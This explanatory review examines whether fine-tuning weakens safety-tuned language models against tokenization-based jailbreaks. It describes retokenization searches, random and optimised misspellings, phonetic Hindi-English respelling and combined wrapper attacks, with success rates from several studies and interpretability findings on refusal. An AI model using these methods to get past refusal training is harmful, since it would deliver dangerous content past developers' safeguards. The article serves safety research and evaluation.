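# Does supervised fine-tuning make safety-tuned language models more vulnerable to tokenization-based jailbreaks?

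## What do tokenization, safety tuning and amplification mean here?

A tokenization-based jailbreak changes the tokens in a harmful request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing, as it normally would. Tokens are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens, and the model reads and writes only those. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and this training uses text split into tokens in the normal way. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, showed that a request can get past the refusal training with every letter unchanged if it is split into an unusual sequence of tokens. Misspelling the request also changes its tokens and can work too.

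Many organisations take a safety-tuned model and train it further on their own material, such as customer-service transcripts or medical questions. They usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Few researchers have directly tested whether this extra training, on harmless data, makes tokenization attacks succeed more often. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, report one such test in an appendix, and the meaning of its result depends a good deal on which comparison they made.

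### One text, many token sequences

Most current models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). Gage introduced BPE in 1994 for data compression, and it later spread to machine translation and then to language models (*Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding*, 2025). BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters or bytes. It counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

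*A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding* (2023) uses the string "picked pickled pickles" as an example. The pairs *pi*, *ic* and *ck* each occur three times, more than any other. Merging *p* with *i*, then *pi* with *c*, then *pic* with *k* produces the token *pick* and shortens the string from 22 symbols to 13.

To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters or bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that this fixed order allows only one output. That output is the text's canonical tokenization. Different token sequences can still decode to the same text, because decoding only joins tokens together and the smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary after the larger ones are added. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 model turns "penguin" into [p, enguin], but [peng, uin] spells the same word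 and is equally valid input.

The number of possible tokenizations grows quickly with the length of a text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give a toy vocabulary that holds all single letters plus *re*, *ol*, *ution* and *revolution*. The canonical form of "revolution" is then one token, but [re, v, ol, ution] and the sequence of single letters are also valid. *Re*, *ol* and *ution* can each stay whole or be split into letters, which gives eight sequences, and the single-token form makes nine. A text of ten such words would have 9¹⁰ tokenizations, about 3.5 billion.

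Researchers measure how far a sequence is from the canonical one in different ways. Wolf and colleagues use depth, the number of tokens a sequence has beyond the canonical count, so [re, v, ol, ution] has depth 3 and the letter-by-letter version has depth 9. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the sequence's length by the canonical length, which gives 4 and 10 for the same two sequences. Neither measure captures every difference. For example, [peng, uin] has depth 0 because the canonical form also has two tokens, but the two sequences have no tokens in common. Depth measures fragmentation, the breaking of familiar tokens into smaller ones. Geh and colleagues instead count inserted tokens and ignore deletions, which puts [peng, uin] at distance 2.

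Retokenization means giving a model the same text as a different valid token sequence. Respelling changes the text itself. If someone types "pengiun", the tokenizer returns the canonical tokenization of that misspelling, which usually differs from the canonical tokenization of "penguin". Both are called tokenization attacks when the aim is to get a harmful request answered, but they differ in two ways that matter for the evidence.

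Anyone can respell a request in an ordinary chat window, but nobody can retokenize one there, because the provider's own tokenizer splits the text. Wolf and colleagues note that retokenization requires control over the numerical token identifiers, which means a model with public weights or a programming interface that accepts those identifiers. Retokenization also leaves the text of the request unchanged, so if the model stops refusing, the cause cannot be a change in what the user asked. Heavy respelling can garble the request, which makes it harder to tell a failure to refuse from a failure to understand.

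### Safety tuning and further fine-tuning

A chat model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers later safety-tune it by training it on examples of good answers and refusals, or on people's preferences between answers, until it reliably refuses harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training on example answers, and it can be used for safety or any other purpose because the method is the same whatever the answers contain.

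For a prompt *x* and a desired answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, SFT adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = − Σⱼ log P_θ(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the next correct answer token, given the prompt and the answer so far. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916, using natural logarithms. Training raises both probabilities. Zheng and colleagues explain that, by convention, the loss leaves out the prompt's own tokens, so the model conditions on the prompt but is not trained to predict it.

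When the data are harmless and normally tokenized, no term in this loss involves a harmful request or an unusual tokenization. Wolf and colleagues make the point about tokenization formally. Training on canonical prompts specifies what the model should do for only one tokenization of each prompt, so any effect on refusal under the other tokenizations is a side effect.

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights or only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common add-on, freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction γBA, where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a scaling constant. The fine-tuned matrix is then W′ = W + γBA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 (the shorter dimension of B and A) adjusts about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

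In the experiments reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, but falls behind when the data exceed the add-on's capacity. The comparison used loss on the training task, and two models with the same loss can differ in other ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, so a safety result for one method may not carry over to the other. The choice of which matrices LoRA adapts also matters. In their LoRA runs, Wolf and colleagues adapt only three matrices in the model's attention layers, and Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA learns markedly worse than LoRA on the other layers.

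Fine-tuning is benign when the data contain nothing harmful and the person doing it does not intend to weaken safety. Malicious fine-tuning is intended to remove refusals, so its success is poor evidence of how fine-tuning on an ordinary customer-service dataset affects safety.

### What counts as a success

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that this definition can cover very different measurements. The rate usually counts requests rather than attempts, so a request tried many times counts as a success if any attempt works. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A published study they criticise used 392 responses per request. With that many attempts and p at 1%, the chance comes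 to 98%. Comparing a single-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate is therefore not very informative.

How safe a model appears also depends on how it picks each token. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, so a request gets one fixed answer. Sampled decoding draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. At temperature 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, while temperature 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding. A model with a 40% chance of complying may look perfectly safe under greedy decoding. Wolf and colleagues report results for both methods, using one greedy answer and eight sampled answers at temperature 1 for each request. Their sampled figure is the share of those answers that are unsafe. This is an average over single attempts, so drawing eight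 samples does not inflate it.

Deciding by hand which of thousands of answers are unsafe is slow, so researchers mostly use a judge, another language model that assesses each answer. Geh and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which gives a score between 0 and 1 for how fully an answer complies with the request. Wolf and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3-8B, which labels each answer safe or unsafe. An average StrongREJECT score of 0.3 is therefore not equivalent to a 30% success rate measured with Llama-Guard-3-8B.

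Judges also make a lot of mistakes. When Wolf and colleagues read 56 answers that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe, only 39 were harmful compliance. Most of the rest were refusals or off-topic. A second judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave lower attack success rates throughout. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges' success rates differed by about 30% for two of the models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between judges on individual answers.

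The harshest assessment comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked four automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found their accuracy close to chance. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out easy refusals, and judges would do better on an ordinary mix of answers. Accuracy on flagged answers still matters, because a reported success rate is a count of those answers. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that retries a request with random character changes had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

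How much damage does this do to a before-and-after comparison? Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. The expected measured rate equals

(true positive rate × true success rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true success rate))

where the true positive rate is the share of unsafe answers the judge catches and the false positive rate is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. If both stay constant, a real change shows up at reduced size but with the right sign. Trouble starts when they move. Suppose the true success rate stays at 30% while the false positive rate goes from 5% to 12%, because the fine-tuned model writes in a way that confuses the judge. The measured rate then climbs by about 5 points and nothing real has happened. This is a live worry with fine-tuned models, which sometimes produce degenerate text such as one token over and over. Wolf and colleagues found that Llama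 Guard labelled 73% of such answers unsafe, against 16% of the others, although they contain nothing harmful. In several of their evaluations they count degenerate answers as safe for that reason.

### The four rates

The question needs four attack success rates: plain requests and altered requests, each before and after fine-tuning. Here is an invented example.

| | Before | After | Rise in percentage points | Rise in odds |
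|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 2% | 6% | 4 | 3.1-fold |
| Altered requests | 30% | 45% | 15 | 1.9-fold |

The bottom row is enough to show whether fine-tuning makes tokenization attacks more successful. Here it does, because their success rate rises from 30% to 45%. Amplification is the stronger claim that altered requests lose more protection than plain ones do. In percentage points, it is the rise on altered requests minus the rise on plain ones, which here is 15 − 4 = 11. A positive number means amplification. The top row is needed to distinguish a weakness specific to tokenization from a general loosening of refusal.

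Reusing altered requests from one model on another can hide a rise in vulnerability after fine-tuning. If a researcher searches for token sequences that defeat the original model and then tries them on the fine-tuned one, they will tend to work better on the original because they were selected to defeat it. Wolf and colleagues run a new search against every model, which measures how vulnerable each one is to an attacker who targets it.

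Whether there is amplification also depends on the scale used. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For plain requests, a rise from 2% to 6% takes the odds from 0.020 to 0.064, a 3.1-fold increase. For altered requests, the odds go from 0.43 to 0.82, a 1.9-fold increase. The odds therefore rise more for plain requests, so there is no amplification on this scale.

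Percentage points count extra harmful answers per hundred attempts, which is what somebody running a service cares about. Amplification without further qualification means the percentage-point version. Odds are better suited to asking about causes. If fine-tuning multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.9 for every request, with no special effect on odd tokenizations, altered requests would go from 30% to 45%, and plain ones from 2% to just under 4%. The increase would be about 13 points larger for altered requests, because multiplying the odds adds few points to a rate near zero. A positive difference in points is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning damages something specific to tokenization.

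Small samples make this worse. With 200 requests per cell, the number Wolf and colleagues hold out for testing, the plain requests in the example produce only 4 unsafe answers before fine-tuning and 12 after. If we treat the four rates as independent, the 95% interval for the 11-point difference runs from about 1 to 21 points, so it only just excludes zero. In odds, the altered rise divided by the plain rise is 0.6, with an interval from about 0.2 to 2, so we could not tell from these data which kind of request had lost more safety.

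## How often do altered requests get past a safety-tuned model?

Researchers have tested safety-tuned models on altered requests far more often before supervised fine-tuning than after it. In most of the tests before fine-tuning, the models refuse nearly all plainly written harmful requests but answer a good share of the same requests once someone alters the tokens or the spelling. That share depends a lot on which judge scores the answers and on whether the attacker searched for an effective alteration or picked one at random.

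### Same letters, different tokens

Geh and colleagues first tested a version of the attack that needs no search. They took one request for malware, drew 16 random tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one, and sampled 32 answers to each. The canonical tokenization tended to get the lowest StrongREJECT scores. For Llama 3, the scores rose with distance and then fell, perhaps because the more distant tokenizations obscured the request's meaning. For OLMo 2, they mostly kept rising. A single request is limited evidence, but it suggested that an attacker may be able to pick tokenizations at random.

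Their main experiment used three collections of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). For each request, they searched for token sequences that raise the chance of compliance, then sampled 32 answers at temperature 1. The average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in all nine combinations of model and collection.

| Score, canonical → searched tokenization | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
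|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B) | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

The gains vary widely by model and dataset. Llama 3's score on AdvBench rises twelvefold, while Gemma 2's score on Malicious rises by only 0.06. The Masterkey scores start high, so these models already answer some of those requests without an attack.

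Geh and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, rate how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a success. By that standard, the success rate on AdvBench rose from 1.1% to 23.7% for Llama 3, from 0.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2, and from 0.3% to 10.8% for OLMo 2.

Geh and colleagues also compared retokenization with three attacks that change the text. On Llama 3, retokenization did better than all three on every collection. On the other two models, at least one of the three did better than retokenization. For example, AutoDAN, which adds text before and after the request, scored 0.429 on AdvBench with Gemma 2, while retokenization scored 0.150.

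Combining retokenization with another jailbreak can work far better than either alone, but the effect varies by model. On OLMo 2, AutoDAN scored 0.239 on AdvBench, retokenization 0.214, and the two together 0.670. On Llama 3, the combination scored only 0.099, well below the 0.275 for retokenization alone. Wolf and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they added a retokenization search to a jailbreak "wrapper", which is text that frames the request. Success on OLMo-2-7B rose from 12% with the wrapper alone to 68% with both. On Llama-3.2-3B it rose from 4% to 25%, still below the 32% for retokenization without a wrapper. Geh and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's safety training covered well-known jailbreaks. If so, adding one to a retokenized request could make the model refuse again.

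Wolf and colleagues provide the most useful baseline because they tested OLMo-2-7B and then fine-tuned the same model. Their test used 200 AdvBench requests that they kept out of the later training.

| Form of the request | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Canonical tokenization | 0% |
| Random retokenization, 21 to 40 added tokens | 22.8% of attempts |
| Searched retokenization, greedy decoding | 40.0% |
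| Searched retokenization, sampled answers | 45.8% |

The true rate on plain requests could be as high as about 1.5%, even with zero out of 200 observed. The 40.0% figure has a 95% interval of about 7 points either way. Two other models gave similar results under greedy decoding. The rate rose from 1.0% on plain requests to 32.0% with the search for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 3.0% to 38.5% for gemma-3-4b.

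Random retokenization succeeds about half as often as the search, but it is much easier to carry out. The search needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, while random retokenization only needs a way to submit token identifiers. It is also easy to repeat. If every attempt on every request had an independent 22.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 92% of the time. The real ten-attempt rate must be lower, since some requests are harder to get through than others, but it could still be well above 22.8%.

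A firm refusal of the plain request also offers little reassurance. Wolf and colleagues tested whether the strength of OLMo-2-7B's refusal under canonical tokenization predicted which requests the search would get past the model. The AUC, which is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.485, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They ran this test before correcting a fault in their evaluation and have not repeated it.

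The two papers report very different success rates for the same attack on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Using AdvBench requests and answers sampled at temperature 1, Geh and colleagues report 10.8% and Wolf and colleagues 45.8%. Much of the gap probably comes from the judges, since a top mark for harmfulness is much harder to reach than Llama Guard's "unsafe" label. But Wolf and colleagues also found two formatting errors in how the attack code handled OLMo, one of which made the model answer without the usual marker that opens its turn. Fixing both errors cut their success rate with greedy decoding from 56.5% to 40.0%. Both errors came from the attack's original implementation, so the OLMo 2 scores of Geh and colleagues may be affected too.

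Even 40.0% probably overstates the share of harmful answers, because Llama Guard flags some harmless answers as harmful. If it did so as often here as in the hand-checked sample, the figure would fall to about 28%. This adjustment is rough because the checked answers date from before the fix. Even after the adjustment, the gap between retokenized and plain requests is very large.

### Misspelled and mixed-language requests

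Respelling can also work without a search. Wolf and colleagues made eight random character substitutions in each of the 200 requests and tokenized the results normally. OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 19.5%, a little below the figure for random retokenization.

Carefully chosen substitutions succeed more often, at least on some models. Wolf and colleagues ran Charmer, an attack that searches for effective character changes, and it succeeded on 50.0% of requests with OLMo-2-7B and 48.0% with Llama-3.2-3B. It succeeded on only 8.5% with gemma-3-4b, although retokenization had reached 38.5% on that model. So a model's resistance to misspelling poorly predicts its resistance to retokenization.

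Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, changed characters in the words that signal danger, optimising the changes to break those words into pieces. They tested five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The changes flipped the "refusal trigger" on 80 to 100% of the requests that each model had refused. The trigger concerns only the first token of the answer, where a refusal normally starts, so a model can fail to open with a refusal and still say nothing harmful. Only 48% of the flips led to harmful output, with a range of 29% to 65% between models.

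Multiplying the two figures gives a harmful-answer rate of 38% to 48% among the refused requests. That is close to the rate for the searched attacks above, though these requests came from a different collection, HarmBench. The exact rate is also uncertain. Li and colleagues found that their three judges agreed on which conditions were worse, but absolute rates could move by 18 points in either direction.

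Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, studied changes that are closer to how people write text messages than random or optimised typos are. They rewrote 460 harmful questions as hypothetical scenarios in English, mixed in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, and then respelled sensitive words by sound, so that "design" might become "dezain". The respelling changed only about 11% of a prompt on average. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and Aswal and Jaiswal averaged the results over six temperature settings.

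| Attack success | English | Hindi-English mix | Mix with phonetic respelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 34% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24% | 65% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 74% | 68% |

Mixing languages and respelling words each raise the attack success rate considerably for Llama and GPT-4o-mini. For Gemma and Mistral, adding respelling to the mixed-language prompts lowers the success rate a little. Mistral already answers most of the English prompts, so altering them can't raise its rate much. GPT-4o-mini judges its own answers in one row of this table, which is a weakness, but its scores agreed well with human labels on the two samples that Aswal and Jaiswal checked.

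Respelling also had little effect when requests were combined with a jailbreak template, a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its rules. Aswal and Jaiswal repeated the test with four templates on four models, and in all sixteen pairings, respelling changed the success rate by no more than 3 points compared with mixing alone.

They wanted to know whether the models still followed what the prompts were asking, so they added a relevance score. The judge marks each answer as relevant, irrelevant or a refusal, and the score is

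relevant answers / (relevant answers + irrelevant answers)

Relevance is the share of a model's answers to a prompt that address the question, not counting refusals. If a model gives six answers, of which three are refusals, two address the question and one is off topic, its relevance is 2/3. Averaged over the respelled prompts, relevance was 99% for GPT-4o-mini and 95% for Llama, so when these models answered, they nearly always addressed the question. It was only 74% for Mistral and 65% for Gemma, down from 94% and 89% on the mixed prompts.

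The judge scores relevance separately from harm, so an answer can count as a successful attack even if it has little to do with the request. Some of Gemma's 55% may be such answers, but the two averages cannot show how many.

### Is tokenization the root cause?

Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that tokenization is the root cause of the weakness they found. They argue that a respelled word reaches the model as several harmless-looking fragments, which don't trigger a refusal. They support this with an analysis of which tokens push Llama-3-8B towards refusing. Their success rates cannot establish that tokenization is the cause, because each step in their comparison changes several things at once.

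Mixing Hindi into an English prompt changes its text, language and tokens, and respelling then changes the text and tokens again. In at least one published example, the respelling step also translates more words into Hindi, turning "purpose" into "uddeshy" and "specific" into "vishisht". The study also has no set of English prompts changed only by respelling. The jump from 34% to 63% on Llama could therefore come from fragmented words, unfamiliar spellings, the extra Hindi, or some blend of these.

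Retokenization avoids the problem. Wolf and colleagues describe an input as a pair, the text and its tokens, and split its probability in two:

P(text, tokens) = P(text) × P(tokens | text)

Most jailbreaks use unusual text that is tokenized in the normal way. Retokenization keeps the text the same and splits it into unusual tokens. This raises the share of requests that get past OLMo-2-7B from 0% to 22.8%. Since the text is identical, the change in tokens must be responsible, which is good evidence that unusual tokens are enough to break refusal.

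Misspellings may not work for the same reason. In that formula's terms, "pengiun" is odd text with an ordinary tokenization. Li and colleagues changed chosen words and found that the damage comes from the safety-related ones. This is closer to an answer, but a fragmented safety word is also misspelled, so the result doesn't separate the two effects. A sharper test would compare two misspellings of the same word that have the same number of wrong letters, only one of which breaks the word into more tokens.

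Fragmentation has trouble explaining at least one failure. Lin, Brown and colleagues found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that adding a single space or other character to the end of the input can be enough to stop a variety of open models from refusing, even though every word of the request stays intact.

The best evidence that the two kinds of attack are linked is that training a model against one also protected it against the other. Zheng and colleagues had conjectured that models read unusual token sequences as if they were misspelled text. Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B to respond to retokenized prompts as it already did to normal ones, without showing it any misspellings. Unsafe answers to requests with eight random character substitutions fell from 19.5% to 0%, and the model did not refuse more harmless instructions containing the same kind of typos.

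The same training did much less against misspellings chosen by search. Charmer's success rate on OLMo-2-7B fell only from 50.0% to 41.6%, although on Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 48.0% to 17.0%. So random typos and odd tokenizations seem to exploit a shared weakness, but misspellings chosen by search also work in some other way. If respelling attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning, the model would be less safe, but only a test with retokenized requests could show that tokenization was the cause.

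## Why does refusal fail when the model still understands the request?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation, which it calls mismatched generalization. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has many abilities that its safety examples don't cover. The model may answer a harmful request that relies on one of those abilities, even though it would refuse the same request stated plainly.

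Their main example was Base64, which encodes text as characters that few people can read. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions written in Base64, and both answered encoded requests of a kind they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models learned Base64 in pretraining, while their safety training probably included no text this unnatural. They class splitting sensitive words into pieces as the same kind of trick.

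That was a guess about the training data, but Li and colleagues checked some of the data for split words. They scanned 30,000 examples from three public alignment datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. The scanner caught at least 99% of known fragmented prompts at the strengths that attacks use, so missed detections don't explain the result. If the sample is representative, fragmented prompts almost certainly make up less than 1 in 10,000 examples in those datasets. Large companies' private data could be different.

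A gap in the data can't be the whole explanation, though. Safety data leaves out most ways to phrase a request, yet models still refuse many phrasings they never saw in training. Under random retokenization, OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe answer on more than three quarters of attempts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the failures to overfitting to patterns in limited safety data, and predicts that alterations a model resists individually will succeed when combined. The combined attacks described earlier only partly fit this prediction, since adding a jailbreak wrapper to retokenization made the attack more effective on OLMo but less effective on Llama. The term "mismatched generalization" describes the pattern, but researchers have had to examine the models' internals to see why refusal carries over to some altered requests and not others.

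### How a model reads a broken word

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (Meta's Llama2-7B has 32). The model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token's position, and every layer updates them in two steps. The attention step copies information between positions, and then the feed-forward step processes each position separately.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that normally form one token and split them at random into two to five. At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry the activations at the last piece most resembled. If the model receives "cats" as [ca, ts] and puts the word back together, the activations at "ts" should come to resemble "cats". In Llama2-7B, this happened for more than 80% of split words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. For misspelled words, the activations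 matched the correct word in only about 40% of cases at the best layer, and 66% in at least one layer. So the later layers seem to receive a less accurate representation of misspelled words than of retokenized ones.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find which parts of the model do this work. This causal test copies one component's activations from one run of a model into a second run, then lets the second run finish. If the result changes, that component carries information the result depends on.

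For example, Llama2-7B reassembles [po, or] into "poor" quite well but does badly with [err, or]. Busigin and Pinter copied one attention output, at the second token in the second of 32 layers, from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which then represented "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the copied output closed 53% of the gap between failing to represent the first run's word and representing it fully. The feed-forward step in the same layer combines the attention output with the local token to form the word. Across twelve models, this reassembly happened mostly in the first 6% to 30% of layers.

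Where a word is split makes a big difference. The split [ad, vanced] works almost as well as "advanced" unsplit. But after [advance, d], Busigin and Pinter found that the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word like "draft" or "diet".

Wolf and colleagues saw the same unevenness when they tested the OLMo-2-7B base model on all 526 possible single splits in twenty short sentences. The median split made the target continuation only about 10% less likely, but splitting "river" into [riv, er] in one sentence made it about 56 times less likely. An attacker who searches over tokenizations therefore has a lot of variation to exploit.

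Do models need the rebuilt words, or do they only happen to form them? Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed three models ordinary test questions one character at a time and then removed the rebuilt words. If *h* is the activations at one position and *w* is the direction that stands for a word, the removal is

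h ← h − (h · w) w

This subtracts the part of *h* that points along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy dropped substantially when word removal began in the early layers, but hardly at all when it began in the late layers. Blocking attention between the letters of the same word in early layers also reduced accuracy. The models seem to rebuild words in the early layers and then use them.

Models differ a lot in how well they understand fragmented text. On a set of easy science questions, character-level input lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.5 for Gemma-2-9B and 35.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. Word recovery scores don't explain this ranking, because Qwen had the lowest score of the three and lost the least accuracy. A small model may leave a heavily fragmented request unanswered because it can't read it.

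None of these word-reassembly experiments used harmful requests. They explain how a model can answer a request whose words are split into pieces, but not why it would fail to refuse one, since a model that has rebuilt the words should also be able to refuse the request.

### Recognising harm and refusing are partly separate

Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. One such direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested this kind of direction in several chat models. Removing it from the activations made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

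Language models represent the harmfulness of a request and the refusal of it along different directions in their activations. *HARC* (2026) compared the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they diverge most in the late layers. When two directions are close to perpendicular, activations can move along one without moving along the other, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. *HARC* proposes that some jailbreaks work this way. This explanation would fit tokenization attacks, but the experiments on those attacks don't measure the two directions separately.

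### Following the signal under respelling

Aswal and Jaiswal looked for the point of failure in Llama-3-8B with their respelled Hindi-English prompts. They began with attribution, which estimates how much each input token contributes to a chosen output, in this case a refusal beginning with words like "I cannot provide". Their method, integrated gradients, moves gradually from a blank input *x′* to the real input *x* and tracks how sensitive the output is to each token along the way:

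score of token i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of the output with respect to xᵢ

Aswal and Jaiswal base their claim that tokenization is the root cause partly on their main example. In the English prompt, the words "hate" and "speech" kept high scores up to layer 16. When "hate" became "haet", which the tokenizer splits into [ha, et], the high scores disappeared.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The study selected prompts on which respelling had worked, with no comparison group of respelled prompts that the model still refused. Its plots omit any token scoring between −0.20 and 0.20, so a word that scored 0.3 in one piece would disappear from the plot if its two halves scored 0.15 each, even though the total was unchanged. In the same example, "discrimination" lost its high score after being translated into Hindi as "bhedbhaav", and "speech" lost its high score without being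 altered. Fragmentation can't directly account for either drop. Attribution, at least as used here, is also correlational. It shows which tokens are associated with a refusal, but the study didn't test what happens when those scores are restored.

Their second method was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. They trained one at each layer to tell harmful English prompts from safe ones, then applied the probes to respelled versions without retraining.

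| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on respelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first layer | about 99% | about 50% |
| Layers 7 to 17 | about 99% | up to about 99% |
| Layers 24 to 32 | about 99% | about 50% |

Since 50% is chance here, the probe fails on respelled prompts at first, works once the early layers have reassembled the words, and fails again near the output. The pattern fits a model that recovers the meaning of a request but then no longer represents it as harmful.

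The probe results have other possible explanations. The safe prompts came from a different dataset than the harmful ones, and the English probe was about 99% accurate even at the earliest layers, where the model has done very little processing. The probe may therefore have learned partly to distinguish subject matter or style. The information may also still be present when accuracy falls to 50%. If respelling shifted every prompt's activations in the same way, the English probe could put them all on one side of its boundary and score 50%, while a new probe trained on respelled prompts separated them easily.

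Aswal and Jaiswal supported the probe result by retraining only layers 18 to 32, which restored the probe's accuracy and roughly halved the attack success rate, so changing the later layers is enough to recover much of the refusal. The result is weaker evidence of where the fault began, because later layers might learn to compensate for a problem that started earlier.

Li and colleagues used activation patching, which doesn't depend on what a probe has learned. Across five model families, they traced the disrupted refusal signal to about the last 30% of layers. In a 32-layer model, those are roughly layers 23 to 32, very close to where the English probe stopped working on Llama-3-8B. Patching shows that activations in these layers affect whether the model refuses. But layers near the output strongly influence the next token regardless of what went wrong earlier, so these layers could also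 be where the model turns information about harm into a refusal.

### The same text with different tokens

Wolf and colleagues' experiments on OLMo-2-7B are the most informative, because retokenization leaves the text unchanged. They trained two probes on canonical prompts, using the activations at the last position before the answer begins. The "refusal probe" separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They call it that because earlier work found that this position encodes refusal rather than harmfulness. The "topic probe" sorts harmful requests into six subjects, such as fraud or malware. They then applied both probes, unchanged, to 63 held-out harmful requests.

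| Tokenization of the request | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random, with the same depth as the attack | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Found by the attack's search | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Random retokenization lowers the scores of both the refusal probe and the topic probe, so unusual tokens do reduce the model's understanding to some extent. The search then lowers the refusal probe's score by another 0.286, or 18 of the 63 requests, but leaves the topic probe's score unchanged. The topic probe still beats the 0.35 that always guessing the most common topic would score, so a good deal of topic information survives.

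This is evidence against the simple explanation that the search finds splits like [advance, d] that make the dangerous words unreadable. If that were true, the topic probe should become less accurate too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because six topics are a coarse test and the rest of a sentence often reveals the topic.

Wolf and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, for tokenizations that would make the topic probe fail, and the results support the separation. They succeeded on 36 of the 49 requests the probe had classified correctly. The refusal probe still classified about 90% of all the requests as harmful, and the model refused about as often as under random retokenization of the same depth. Wolf and colleagues obtained these figures before correcting their formatting errors and have not rerun the experiment.

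The distance between activations shows a similar pattern. It was measured for each request as how far retokenization moved the activations at the final position, relative to their original size.

| Squared distance from canonical | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, random retokenization | 0.358 | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.346 |
| Harmful, random retokenization | 0.413 | 0.664 | 0.546 | 0.454 |
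| Harmful, searched retokenization | 0.391 | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.583 |

At layer 16, retokenization has moved harmful requests roughly 1.4 times as far as harmless ones (about twice the squared distance). One plausible reason is that a harmful request in its canonical form carries a strong refusal signal, so retokenization can remove more of it. Searched and random tokenizations are about equally far from canonical at layer 16, and their distances diverge only in later layers. The work on respelling also found the problem in the later layers.

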